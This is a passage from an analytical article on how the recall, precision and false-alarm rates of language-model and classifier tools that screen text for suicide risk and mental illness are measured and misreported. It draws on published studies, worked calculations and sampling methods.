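For LLaMA-3, precision is (0.373 × 0.98) / (1.96 − 0.373), or 23%. Combining this with the accuracy gives counts consistent with a sample of 125 people with PTSD and 428 without it.

| | With PTSD, flagged (of 125) | Without PTSD, flagged (of 428) | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
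|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone | 125 | 428 | 23% | 23% | 0.369 |
| LLaMA-3, 512-token pieces | 123 | 412 | 23% | 25% | 0.373 |
| LLaMA-3, 2,048-token pieces | 107 | 336 | 24% | 36% | 0.377 |
| LLaMA-3, reasoning first | 35 | 154 | 19% | 56% | 0.223 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 24 | 3 | 89% | 81% | 0.315 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | none | 77% | 0 |

LLaMA-3 flagged 412 of the 428 people without PTSD, a specificity of 4%. Its F1 was almost the same as it would have been if it had flagged everyone. It also flagged about 97% of the people without depression and 97% of those without anxiety. When it reasoned before answering, it flagged 28% of the people with PTSD and 36% of those without, which is worse than chance.

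The wording of the task may be partly to blame. The prompt printed in the paper asks about "signs of a psychiatric disorder" without naming one, although Zhu and colleagues describe prompts tailored to each disorder. The interviewers had also asked every participant to talk about something painful, so a model screening for distress would detect it in nearly every transcript.

GPT-4.1 Mini missed 101 of the 125 people with PTSD, but it was about 27 times more likely to flag a person with PTSD than a person without it. For LLaMA-3, the ratio was 1.02. The estimate of 27 is based on only three false alarms, and the true ratio could easily be half that. Even so, a model that separates people this well at a strict threshold might have found many more cases at a looser one if Zhu and colleagues had obtained a probability from it.

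Even a strong preference for recall doesn't make LLaMA-3 worth using. If a missed case counts as much as 20 false alarms, GPT-4.1 Mini's errors add up to the equivalent of 2,023 false alarms, LLaMA-3's to 452, and flagging everyone to 428. With 512-token pieces, LLaMA-3 beats both alternatives only when a missed case counts as much as about 4 to 8 false alarms. Above that, the service would do better to interview all 553 people without the software. Zhu and colleagues suggest that high-recall models could serve as early warnings even at low precision, because a flag may prompt someone to seek advice. But a warning that goes to 97% of people gives each of them almost no information about their own condition.

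The abstract reports "up to 89% accuracy and 98% recall" for PTSD, but the two figures belong to different models. LLaMA-3 had the 98% recall, while the 89% accuracy came from a classifier trained on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from RoBERTa, an older language model. That classifier's recall was 29%. Its scores are consistent with finding four of the 14 people with PTSD in a test set of 100 and raising one false alarm. Flagging nobody in that set would have been 86% accurate.

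The most useful PTSD model in the study was probably a RoBERTa model that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned, or trained further, on their own interviews. It found 9 of the 14 people with PTSD and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 86. They also fine-tuned LLaMA-3 on data with extra copies of the PTSD cases, but this oversampling did not produce high recall. One version found 4 of 21 people with PTSD and wrongly flagged 25 of 90 without it.

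### Rewording the prompt

Developers without access to a model's logits often try to make it more sensitive by changing its instructions. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* compares three prompts on 23,200 Reddit posts, half from a suicide support forum and half from a forum for teenagers. One prompt asked for a balanced expert judgement, one told the model to be sceptical, and one told it to treat subtle signs as enough to flag a post. The paper reports recall and F1, and because the two halves are the same size, the false alarm rate can be calculated from them.

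| | Recall | Non-suicidal posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, expert prompt | 84.8% | 14% |
| GPT-5, sceptical prompt | 89.9% | 15% |
| GPT-5, sensitive prompt | 99.98% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini, expert prompt | 90.5% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, sceptical prompt | 93.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, sensitive prompt | 99.7% | 54% |
| BERT, trained on similar posts | 96.7% | 2% |

The sensitive prompt worked like a very low threshold. It raised GPT-5's recall to almost 100% but made it flag four in five posts from the teenagers' forum. Prompts are also an unreliable way to set a threshold. Raising a numerical threshold never increases the number of posts flagged, but the sceptical prompt, which was meant to flag fewer posts than the expert one, flagged more. This may be because it tells the model to default to "non-suicide" and then lists school pressure, isolation and chronic stress among the risk factors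 to consider strongly.

BERT, a small model from 2018, did better than either large model did under the expert and sceptical prompts. It had an advantage because its training posts came from the same two forums as the test posts, and each post's label is the forum it came from. The large models had to judge whether a post was suicidal, and some posts on a suicide support forum are not.

The prompt's wording can also improve the ranking itself. Adding the two example transcripts to Chen and colleagues' prompt raised AUROC from 0.841 to 0.883. The data included only 56 people with PTSD, so a gain of that size could be due to chance.

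### Long transcripts and long conversations

Developers who split a long transcript into pieces have to combine the pieces' scores. Suppose an interview is split into eight pieces, and the person describes flashbacks in only one of them. That piece scores 0.90 and the other seven score 0.05. The average is 0.16, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 misses the person. If it uses the highest score, 0.90, it flags them.

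Taking the maximum score across pieces gives the classifier another chance to raise a false alarm with each piece. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless pieces, and its mistakes on different pieces are independent, it will wrongly flag 34% of harmless eight-piece interviews. Longer interviews have more pieces, so talkative people get more false alarms than quiet ones. A higher threshold for the maximum offsets the extra false alarms. Whether the maximum then beats the average depends on the condition. It should suit suicidal thoughts, which a person may mention once, better than depression, which tends to affect a whole conversation.

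The size of the pieces matters too. Cutting the Kent State interviews into pieces of 512 tokens instead of 2,048 led LLaMA-3 to flag 16 more people with PTSD and 76 more without it. Only 17% of those extra alerts were right, about the same as choosing at random among the people LLaMA-3 had not flagged at 2,048 tokens. Zhu and colleagues suggest that short, focused passages help the model detect symptoms, but these numbers look more like the result of the model flagging more people in general.

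Another approach keeps the messages in order. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025) used 1,348 sessions from krisenchat, a German text helpline for young people. A language model turned each message into an embedding. A second network, an LSTM, then read the embeddings one by one, carrying information forward from each message to the next. It sorted sessions into three groups: not suicidal, suicidal ideation, and what Thomas and colleagues call advanced engagement, which includes a method, a plan or an attempt.

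For advanced engagement, the model had a recall of 72% and a precision of 69%. A version built on older word embeddings had a recall of 28% and a precision of 67%, so the gain in recall did not come from flagging more freely. The better model missed 28% of the sessions with advanced engagement, but it classed only about 1% of all suicidal sessions as not suicidal, so it mostly erred by confusing ideation with advanced engagement. Those young people would still have set off an alert, though perhaps with less urgency than they needed. The precision would not carry over to the helpline, because Thomas and colleagues oversampled the test set as well as the training set until the three groups were equal in size.

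In a chatbot conversation, a language model may become worse at noticing a suicidal remark the later it comes, even if the whole conversation fits in its context window. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, with and without suicidal ideation, up to 200 turns into psychotherapy and synthetic transcripts. They tested 49 language models and eight clinicians on detecting the ideation. F1 scores fell in every model family as the statements appeared later, though larger and newer models did better. The clinicians' F1 was 0.86 both at the start and at 200 turns, but eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns.

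Repeating the instructions late in the conversation recovered most of the loss in therapy transcripts, adding a median of 0.12 to F1. It recovered much less when the preceding conversation was adversarial. Repeating the instructions is easy and seems to improve detection itself, since merely flagging more transcripts would be unlikely to raise F1 so much. But we can't tell from F1 whether the models had been missing cases or raising false alarms.

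### Better information

The most convincing gains in recall come from giving the classifier more information. Zuromski, Low and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting suicide risk among U.S. servicemembers and veterans*, built a classifier for RallyPoint, a social network for American military personnel with nearly two million users. They labelled 7,967 posts for whether the writer described their own current or past suicidal thoughts or behaviour. They also wrote 230 suicidal posts for the training data, modelled on the labelled posts and on phrases from their other social media research. New examples can teach a classifier phrases it hasn't seen, which copies of existing posts can't do.

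A logistic regression on weighted word counts had a recall of 44% and a precision of 35%. Zuromski and colleagues explain why with two sentences, one about giving up on a test and one about giving up on life. The sentences use nearly the same words, so a model based on word counts can barely distinguish them. RoBERTa, which processes words in context, reached a recall of 73% and a precision of 65%.

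They then added information from outside the text, such as the tags a user had put on the post, how many contacts the user had and how much attention their posts got. Recall rose to 85%, with precision of 64%. The model found 94 of the 110 suicidal posts in the test set, up from about 80, while false alarms among the 1,169 other posts rose from about 43 to 52. That is less than one extra false alarm for each extra case found. Lowering a threshold usually adds more, and setting B adds 186 for each extra case.

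Part of that difference comes from prevalence, since almost 9% of the test posts were suicidal. If 1% were, precision would be 16% at the same recall and specificity. However, Zuromski and colleagues had used keywords to pick posts that were likely to be suicidal, so the non-suicidal test posts were unusually hard to classify. The false alarms they checked mentioned topics such as PTSD, drug use or being bullied. The model should raise fewer false alarms on everyday posts about deployment or careers.

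Most of the 16 misses were ambiguous even to people. In one, the writer said they would never tell a doctor about having suicidal thoughts, which may or may not mean they had them. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch posts like that would also flag many others.

Zuromski and colleagues trained their classifier with class weights and put recall ahead of precision. An alert on RallyPoint only shows the user a suggestion about where to find help, and a user who doesn't need it can scroll past. This reasoning fits the cost ratios worked out earlier. They write that precision might have to come first if an alert led to a welfare check or a hospital stay.

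Training on relevant text helps as well. Chen and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa with versions trained further on mental health posts from Reddit. AUROC for PTSD rose from 0.576 to 0.754 for BERT and from 0.596 to 0.754 for RoBERTa. They tested on a fifth of 189 interviews, or about 38 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Adding a second model

Letting either of two classifiers raise an alert increases both recall and false alarms. Requiring both to agree sharply reduces false alarms but also lowers recall, because a case missed by either classifier is lost. If the first has a recall of 98% and the second 90%, requiring agreement finds 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.88, or 88% of cases. Adding a reviewer who recognises 95% of the cases that reach them lowers this to 84%.

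Multiplying the two models' recall assumes that they miss cases independently. If they miss the same ones, the chain's recall can be slightly higher, but never higher than that of its weakest stage, here 90%. A developer who reports only the final model's recall, measured on texts that an earlier filter let through, therefore overstates the recall of the whole chain.

Losing recall this way can be a good bargain. Suppose that setting B runs first and that a different model, with the same recall and specificity as setting A, checks its alerts. For 100,000 people at 1% prevalence, and assuming independent errors, the results are:

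| | Cases found | False alarms | Total cost, R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting B alone | 980 | 19,800 | 20,200 |
| Second model alone | 900 | 4,950 | 6,950 |
| Either may flag | 998 | 23,760 | 23,800 |
| Both must flag | 882 | 990 | 3,350 |

Compared with the second model alone, the chain finds 18 fewer people and raises 3,960 fewer false alarms. In practice the reduction in false alarms would be smaller, because both models will often wrongly flag the same sad posts. The second model has to be different from the first, because running the same classifier again at a higher threshold is equivalent to setting A.

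In *Two-Stage Voting*, BERT classifies the short posts it is confident about, roughly two-thirds of the total, and its decision is final whether positive or negative. The rest go to a second stage, which has two versions. In one, GPT models with the three prompts vote alongside BERT. In the other, a language model fills in a short form on each post, covering intent, level of distress, any plan or farewell, and whether the language is metaphorical. Simple classifiers then combine the form with BERT's score.

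BERT alone had a recall of 96.7% and flagged 1.9% of the non-suicidal posts. With the form, recall was 98.1% and the share of non-suicidal posts flagged was 2.1%; with voting, they were 98.7% and 3.6%. At 1% prevalence, the form would add about 18 false alarms for each extra case found over BERT alone, and moving from the form to voting would add about 240. A service that considers one missed case as bad as 20 false alarms would do better to use the form without voting. These rates come from two very different forums. They would be worse where the non-suicidal posts are also about despair.

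The paper also reports an F1 of over 99% on 1,605 posts, all written by a language model, that express suicidal thoughts only indirectly. The second stage caught indirect language that BERT missed, raising recall from 88% to over 99%. The test can't measure false alarms because every post was suicidal, so a program that flagged every post would have scored 100%.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

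Some systems pass the cases they are unsure about to a human. Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DiGrI*, trained a model to sort 500 Reddit users into five levels of suicide risk and to abstain when uncertain. Four psychiatrists had assigned the true levels. When the model had to decide every case, recall was 0.62 and precision 0.68. When it could abstain on half of them, recall rose to 0.85 and precision to 0.77.

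Those figures cover only the users that the model kept. The recall of the whole system also depends on what the reviewers do with the other half, which the study did not test. The reported recall is also lenient because it counts an error as a miss only if the model put someone at too low a level. By the paper's measure of robustness, 76% of users were either placed correctly or handed over to reviewers. Since half were handed over, the model placed only about half of those it kept at exactly the right level.

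The workload could be heavy. Handing over half of 100,000 users would mean 50,000 reviews, compared with 20,780 alerts at setting B. But a general population would contain a much larger share of people who are clearly not at risk than these forums did, so a model should make uncertain predictions for a smaller share of users.

When a service refers uncertain cases to a reviewer, the reviewer's time is better spent on cases near the alert threshold, where a little more information could change what the service does. Many methods instead refer cases that score near 50%, where the two answers are about equally likely. But if a missed case counts as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 4.8%, so someone with a 50% chance of being suicidal is far above it and should get an alert at once.

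## Labelling and testing so that measured recall can be trusted

A tool's measured recall depends on how the true cases were identified. A recall of 95% may mean that the tool found 95% of the people whom a clinician diagnosed after an interview, or 95% of the posts that appeared on a particular forum. Only the first figure measures how well the tool finds people with the condition.

### What counts as a case

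A structured clinical interview is the strongest reference standard in common use. Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, used one as the reference for testing five language models on 555 transcripts, largely from the same Kent State interviews as in the earlier study. Clinicians had diagnosed depression in 81 participants, or 14.6%. The best model was right about depression 86% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 85% of the time. The recorded conversations included no questions about symptoms, so some participants may have said nothing that would reveal their depression to any reader. Counting them as misses may understate how well the model interprets what people say, but a service needs to count them to know how many depressed people it overlooks.

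Questionnaires are cheaper, but they misclassify some people, which distorts recall measured against them. The PHQ-9 has a recall and specificity of 88%, so if 100 of 1,000 people are depressed, it labels 88 of them as cases, along with 108 people who are not depressed. Tested against those 196 labels, a perfect detector of depression would appear to have a recall of 45%, while a program that imitated the questionnaire exactly would score 100%.

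Most studies of social media rely on annotators who judge a single post. For *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025), psychologists and trained assessors graded 1,200 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit support forum, on a clinical scale from 0 to 6. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Other studies use annotators with less training, such as the computer science lecturer and four undergraduates who labelled most of the posts for *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025). Even a high kappa shows only that annotators judge the same text in the same way. None of these annotators met the writers, so their labels can't show who was suicidal.

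### Messages that could go either way

Annotators also have to decide where suicidal ideation begins. In *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media*, 28% of posts fell in the lowest of four grades, 45% expressed suicidal thoughts without a plan, 18% included a plan or self-harm, and 9% described an attempt. Counting every post above the lowest grade as a case would make 72% of the posts cases, while counting only the top two grades would make 27% cases.

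Past attempts cause a similar problem. The guidelines for *RSD-15K* (2025), another set of graded posts, put any mention of a previous attempt in the "attempt" category, whether or not the writer is suicidal now. Someone describing their recovery from an attempt ten years ago therefore counts as a case. That may suit a study of lifetime risk, but a crisis team would probably consider an alert about that person a false alarm.

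Labelling ambiguous messages as suicidal or not suicidal changes both the miss rate and the false alarm rate, even when the tool's alerts stay the same. For example, a tool might screen 1,000 messages, of which 50 are clearly suicidal, 50 are ambiguous and 900 are clearly not suicidal. It flags 45 of the clearly suicidal messages, 20 of the ambiguous ones and 18 of the clearly non-suicidal ones.

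| | Ambiguous messages count as cases | Ambiguous messages count as non-cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 35 | 5 |
| False alarms | 18 | 38 |
| Recall | 65% | 90% |
| Precision | 78% | 54% |

A developer who wants to advertise high recall will get a higher figure from the second column. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* followed that rule, labelling a post as negative when annotators lacked the context to be sure. The rule is reasonable for studying explicit disclosure. But a service that prioritises recall to avoid missing anyone should worry most about the ambiguous messages, and the rule removes them from the denominator of recall. It is better to keep "ambiguous" as a third label and report both columns.

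Some guidelines barely mention messages such as "I hope I don't wake up tomorrow." For *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026), annotators chose between one category for overt suicidal intention, past attempts or concrete planning and another for public matters or casual conversation, such as talk of sport or holidays. A message like this fits neither category well.

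### Posts labelled by forum

Labelling posts by the forum they came from takes almost no effort, because nobody has to read them. Balakrishnan (2025), in *Online suicide ideation detection (OnSIDe)*, used a public file of 232,074 Reddit posts in which every post from r/SuicideWatch is labelled "suicidal" and every post from r/teenagers "non-suicidal". A model that combined BERT with a second network had a reported recall of 92.76%. Other researchers have reported accuracies of around 98% on Reddit posts.

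Even the reported recall needs careful reading because it averages the model's success on suicidal posts and on other posts. The paper's counts show that the model found 12,394 of 13,686 suicidal posts, which is a recall of 90.6%, and correctly left 95.0% of the others unflagged. Balakrishnan then tested the model on 9,119 tweets and reported a recall of 83.77%, exactly the same as the accuracy. Recall always equals accuracy when researchers average it over the classes in proportion to their size, so the figure doesn't show how many suicidal tweets the model missed.

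The larger problem is that the non-suicidal posts are too easy to tell apart from the suicidal ones. Common word pairs in them include "min craft" (from the game Minecraft), "discord server" and "video game", while the suicidal posts often contain "want die" and "want kill". A classifier can separate these without learning much about suicide. In real screening, the difficult non-cases are people worried about a suicidal friend, people joking about an exam, and people who are miserable but have no thoughts of killing themselves, and gaming vocabulary would identify few of them.

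The labels also record where someone posted, which is only a rough guide to what they wrote. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) reports that 84% of users' first posts in r/SuicideWatch explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an acute crisis. If that share holds for the whole forum, a perfect detector of such disclosures would have a recall of only 84% against the forum label. A model with 97% recall must be flagging many of the remaining posts for some other reason, perhaps because they sound like the forum. Among the same users, 87% had written nothing explicitly suicidal elsewhere on Reddit beforehand, and the other 13% had expressed only vague distress. High recall on the forum is therefore weak evidence that a tool would notice these people anywhere else.

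Researchers can even lose track of which forum a label stands for. *Detecting Suicidal Ideation in Text with Interpretable Deep Learning* (2025) uses a file with the same number of posts, 232,074, but describes the non-suicidal half as coming from r/depression. The word pairs suggest that it came from r/teenagers, at least in Balakrishnan's copy. The difference matters because suicidal posts are much harder to tell from r/depression posts than from r/teenagers posts, and many r/depression posts would be suicidal despite being labelled non-suicidal.

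### Checking the labels

The Bluesky study is more useful because its team measured how accurate its labels were. The researchers collected public posts containing words linked to suicide or mental illness and had Llama-3-8B, a small language model, label each one. Two annotators independently labelled 276 of the posts with suicide-related words and settled their disagreements. They judged 65 posts to be suicidal, of which Llama found 36, a recall of 55%. It wrongly labelled only two others as suicidal. Many of the posts it missed were short or expressed a wish to die indirectly.

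For mental health more broadly, Llama made the opposite mistake. It labelled 152 of 250 posts as personal disclosures of distress, but the annotators accepted only 42 of those. The rest included awareness campaigns, comments about public figures and people calling the news depressing. Classifiers trained on Llama's labels scored an F1 of up to 0.905 when tested against more of its labels. The labels scored only 0.431 against the annotators, so the classifiers had largely learned to repeat Llama's mistakes. The annotators had no clinical training, and their kappa on this broader task was only 0.595, so part of the gap between their labels and Llama's reflects a category that people also find hard to apply.

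A harder check is to test a model on people with a clinical diagnosis. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues did this for schizophrenia in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019). They trained four models. The first learned from Twitter users who followed a schizophrenia support organisation, and the second from people who had publicly stated that they had the diagnosis. For the third, psychiatrists read a sample of posts from 635 people who had made such statements, and the model learned from the 153 whose statements they judged genuine. The fourth learned from diagnosed patients. The researchers tested all four models on the same 20 patients and 9 healthy people.

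| What the model learned from | Recall in cross-validation | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of the organisation | 94% | 2 | 5 |
| Public statements of diagnosis | 81% | 12 | 7 |
| Statements psychiatrists judged genuine | 88% | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnosed patients | 80% | 14 | 1 |

The model with the highest recall on its own kind of data found two of the 20 patients. The third model found more patients than the model trained on patients did, but its recall alone is misleading because it flagged nearly everybody, including eight of the nine healthy people.

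The tests differed in more than their labels. The first three models were trained on Twitter posts, but 99% of the posts from patients and healthy participants came from Facebook. The fourth model had the advantage of being trained on data from the same platform and clinics it was tested on. The sample was also very small, but a drop from 94% to 10% is too large to be due to chance.

A developer can't interview every user but can often assess a small sample clinically. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) recommends comparing a proxy label with an established clinical measure in at least some of the participants. A strong correlation in that group is evidence that the proxy label also reflects mental health in the other participants.

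### What carries over from a test to real use

Researchers usually enrich their test sets, adding cases until there are enough to study, which inflates precision. On Balakrishnan's test posts, 39% of which were labelled suicidal, 92% of the model's flags were right. At 1% prevalence, about 15% would be right, as for setting A, even if the model performed as well on real messages as on r/teenagers posts.

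Kitchen and colleagues describe the same pattern in 11 studies that predicted suicide. Precision was strongly correlated with the suicide rate (0.97), while recall had no clear relationship with it (0.26). With only 11 studies, the analysis could easily have missed a modest relationship with recall.

Recall and specificity carry over to a new setting only if the cases and non-cases there resemble those in the test. Enrichment often changes both groups. Blum and colleagues found their suicidal posts by looking for tags that the writers had added, such as "suicidal thoughts". Their detector's 91% recall therefore applies to posts that young people were willing to label as suicidal. Posts without such tags may be harder to detect.

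The mix of non-cases matters just as much for specificity. Of Blum and colleagues' 1,438 non-suicidal posts, 138 were hard ones that carried a suicide tag, and the other 1,300 were random posts without the tags or certain phrases. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 30% of hard posts and 0.5% of easy ones. If one non-case in ten is hard, its false alarm rate would be 3.5%. The rate would be 0.8% on a general forum where one in a hundred is hard, and 15% on a helpline where half of the non-cases mention suicide. If developers report the rates for hard and easy posts separately, a service can estimate its own false alarm rate from its mix of posts.

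The cleanest way to measure recall is to label everything a group of people wrote. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) did this for 22 teenagers in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, using phones that recorded what the teenagers typed in messages, searches and other apps. Human coders judged 749 of the 171,468 entries (0.44%) to be related to suicide. A list of words and phrases adapted to teenage slang found 86% of those 749 entries, with a precision of 57%.

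When the researchers repeated the test on younger children at lower risk, only 0.06% of entries concerned suicide and F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.40. With the same recall and specificity as before, the lower prevalence alone would have reduced F1 to about 0.27. The list therefore seems to have done somewhat better than expected among the younger children, probably because it raised fewer false alarms per entry.

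The study also shows why "suicide-related" needs a definition. In a larger set of entries, the coders read all 8,247 that the list had flagged and found that 53% were about suicide. They estimated that 20% of those were jokes or exaggeration and only 14.5% expressed the teenager's own serious, current suicidal thoughts or behaviour. That is roughly one in 13 flagged entries. The 86% recall is for any mention of suicide, and recall for serious suicidal thoughts could be higher or lower.

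### How many cases a test needs

A test that finds 95 of 100 cases has a recall of 95%, but another 100 cases would give a slightly different result. The Wilson interval, a standard method, gives the range of true recalls that fit the data:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured recall, n is the number of true cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the tool detects 95 of 100 true cases, the interval runs from 0.89 to 0.98, so the tool may miss as few as 2% of cases or as many as 11%. If it detects 19 of 20, the measured recall is the same but the interval runs from 0.76 to 0.99.

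Perfect recall on a test set is also an uncertain estimate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of finding all of 30 cases is (1 − m)³⁰. This falls to 5% when m is 9.5%, so a tool that misses nearly one case in ten would still find every case in about one such test out of 20. As a rough rule, if a tool misses none of n cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n.

Only the cases count towards n, which makes enrichment tempting. To find 100 cases by reading messages at random, a team must read 10,000 messages at 1% prevalence, about 23,000 at the rate among Bloom and colleagues' older teenagers, and about 160,000 at the rate among the younger children.

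Even these intervals can be too narrow. Bloom and colleagues give an interval of 0.84 to 0.88 for their recall, which is about as wide as expected if the 749 entries were independent. But the entries came from at most 22 teenagers, each with their own habits of speech. If a few of them wrote most of the entries, recall for the next 22 teenagers could easily fall outside that range. A team in this position should calculate its interval by resampling whole people instead of entries.

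Many papers give no confidence interval. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues complain in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* that researchers report results to two or three decimal places and then rank models by differences that could be due to chance.

### Misses that nobody reads

Recall is the hardest metric to measure once a tool is in use. Staff read the flagged messages and learn the precision within days, but nobody reads the unflagged ones, and a person the tool missed usually looks the same in the records as a person who was fine. In Bloom and colleagues' full data of over six million entries, coders read only the flagged ones, so they could check precision there but not recall.

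The remedy is to read a random sample of what the tool did not flag. If U messages went unflagged, and reviewers read s of them and find k cases, then

estimated missed cases = U × k / s

estimated recall = cases found / (cases found + estimated missed cases)

Suppose a tool screens 100,000 messages in a month and flags 2,000, of which 800 are true cases. Reviewers read 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged messages and find two cases, which implies about 196 missed cases and a recall of 80%. But with only two cases found, the true rate among unflagged messages could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.7%, so recall could be anywhere from 53% to 97%. If reviewers read 10,000 messages and find 20 cases, the estimate is still 80%, but the range narrows to 73–87%. Reading 10,000 messages at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours.

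Reviewers can save time by reading a larger share of the messages that scored just below the threshold. Say they read 1,000 of the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages and find 30 cases, then read 4,000 of the other 93,000 and find two. Scaling each count up to its full group gives 150 and about 47 missed cases, nearly the same total as before. This estimate is about as precise as the one from 10,000 messages, with half the reading. Reviewers still need to sample the low-scoring group, because the tool is most wrong about the cases there.

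Reviewers should not know which messages the tool flagged. Mixing some flagged messages into the pile they review helps, since people who expect to find nothing tend to overlook cases.

Blum and colleagues checked a sample of 200 of their untagged posts and found one that was suicidal. Even at that low rate, a forum with 100,000 untagged posts would contain 500 suicidal ones, almost as many as the 569 they had found through tags. The confidence interval around the rate is very wide, from about 0.01% to 2.8%.

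The same calculation raises the estimated recall of Llama's labels for Bluesky from 55% to 73%. Llama had labelled 14% of the checked posts as suicidal, compared with 26% of the whole collection, so the check over-represented posts labelled non-suicidal. The annotators found 29 suicidal posts among the 238 checked posts with that label. Scaling up to all 6,166 such posts gives about 750 missed cases, against about 2,065 that Llama found. This estimate assumes that the researchers chose the checked posts at random within each label. Even a classifier that copied Llama's labels perfectly would miss more than a quarter of the suicidal posts in the collection. The estimate excludes posts that contained none of the keywords, because they were never collected.

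Reading unflagged text can't identify cases among people who wrote nothing relevant, so someone has to ask them. In a neighbouring field, *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* tested a program that searched the clinical notes of 414 patients for problems such as poor housing or lack of money, and compared the results with a survey of the same patients. Depending on the problem, the program found between 0% and 16.4% of those the patients reported, though some of the misses were probably program errors rather than gaps in the notes.

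### Recall for each group

An overall recall can hide a group that the tool mostly misses. Setting A finds 900 of 1,000 cases, but if it screens two groups with one threshold, it could still miss most cases in the smaller group. That group might be people who write in a second language, or who hint at suicide instead of naming it.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
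| Cases found | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Missed cases | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Recall | 95% | 45% | 90% |

The smaller group has a tenth of the cases and more than half of the misses.

Recall can differ widely between groups of patients in practice. Coley, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide*, studied nearly 14 million mental health visits at seven American health systems. They trained models on the health records of half of the patients and tested them on the other half. When they flagged the 10% of visits with the highest scores, one model found 62% of the visits by White patients that preceded a suicide within 90 days, compared with 28% for patients whose race was not recorded and 10% for Black patients.

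Lower risk may explain part of the difference for Black patients. Their visits preceded a suicide about a fifth as often as those of White patients, so even accurate scores would put fewer of their visits in the top 10%. But lower risk can't explain the results for patients of unrecorded race, who had the highest suicide rate, or for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, whose rate was close to that of White patients. The model ranked visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.83 for White patients.

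Another cause is that the models had few examples of suicide in smaller groups to learn from. In the whole dataset, 2,134 visits by White patients preceded a suicide, compared with 65 by Black patients and 21 by American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Coley told the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2021) that current methods aim for the best performance across the whole population, so accuracy for the largest group outweighs accuracy for the smaller ones.

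Small numbers also make disparities hard to measure. The interval for Black patients in Coley and colleagues' study was wide, from 0% to 23%, but still far below the figure for White patients. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports a recall of zero for Black patients in some tests, which included either one or twelve Black patients who had attempted suicide. Missing the only case in a test is almost no evidence about true recall. Missing all twelve would mean the true recall was probably below about 22%.

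Some models do better. Healio (2023) reports that Papini and colleagues' model for suicide attempts performed well across racial and ethnic groups. A service can't assume either result for its own tool, particularly if earlier tests didn't include people like its users. One of the models examined in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* had previously been validated on 77,973 patients, none of whom were recorded as American Indian.

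Biased labels can completely hide a disparity. *Electronic Health Record Phenotyping of Pediatric Suicide-Related Emergency Department Visits* compares hospital codes with experts' reading of the full records. Among young people who came in with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, staff were less likely to enter a suicide-related code for boys, younger children, and Black and Hispanic patients. Suppose 100 Black boys are suicidal and staff code only 50. A tool that finds 45 of the coded boys and 10 of the others has a true recall of 55%, but a test against the codes would show 90%. In a follow-up, *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm*, codes and recorded complaints had an AUROC of 0.90 for girls aged 6 to 12 and 0.68 for Hispanic boys of the same age.

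There is less evidence for tools that read what people write or say. In the Kent State interviews, all five language models were more accurate about depression for men than for women. GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, was right about 91% of the men and 82% of the women. A model that nearly always answered "no" would produce the same pattern if depression was more common among the women, so these figures don't show that GPT-4.1 Mini missed a larger share of depressed women than of depressed men. Recall for each sex would show whether it did.

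Zhu and colleagues also examined GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations of its answers. The explanations contained more symptom words when the model missed people with PTSD than when it identified them (6.3 on average, against 4.7). When it missed people with an anxiety disorder, its explanations more often mentioned coping, daily functioning or support from others. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model often detects symptoms but gives them less weight when a person seems to be managing. If so, it would tend to miss people who hold down a job and talk about their friends, however ill they are.

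The symptom count is weak evidence that the model noticed the participants' symptoms, because it came from matching keywords. In the paper's sample answer, the model answers "no" and lists symptoms that the participant does not have, such as hopelessness. Unless the count excluded such mentions, it would include symptoms that the model had listed as absent. The finding about coping is easier to believe, though a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

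Groups also differ in vocabulary. The teenagers in Bloom and colleagues' study wrote "kms" for "kill myself" and "sewerslidal" for "suicidal". Two older phrase lists, written for a crisis text line and an online mental health service, did worse on their messages than a list adapted to teenage slang. Even a good model can miss indirect language. Balakrishnan's model, for example, misclassified a post from someone who woke up every morning cursing themselves for not having died in their sleep.

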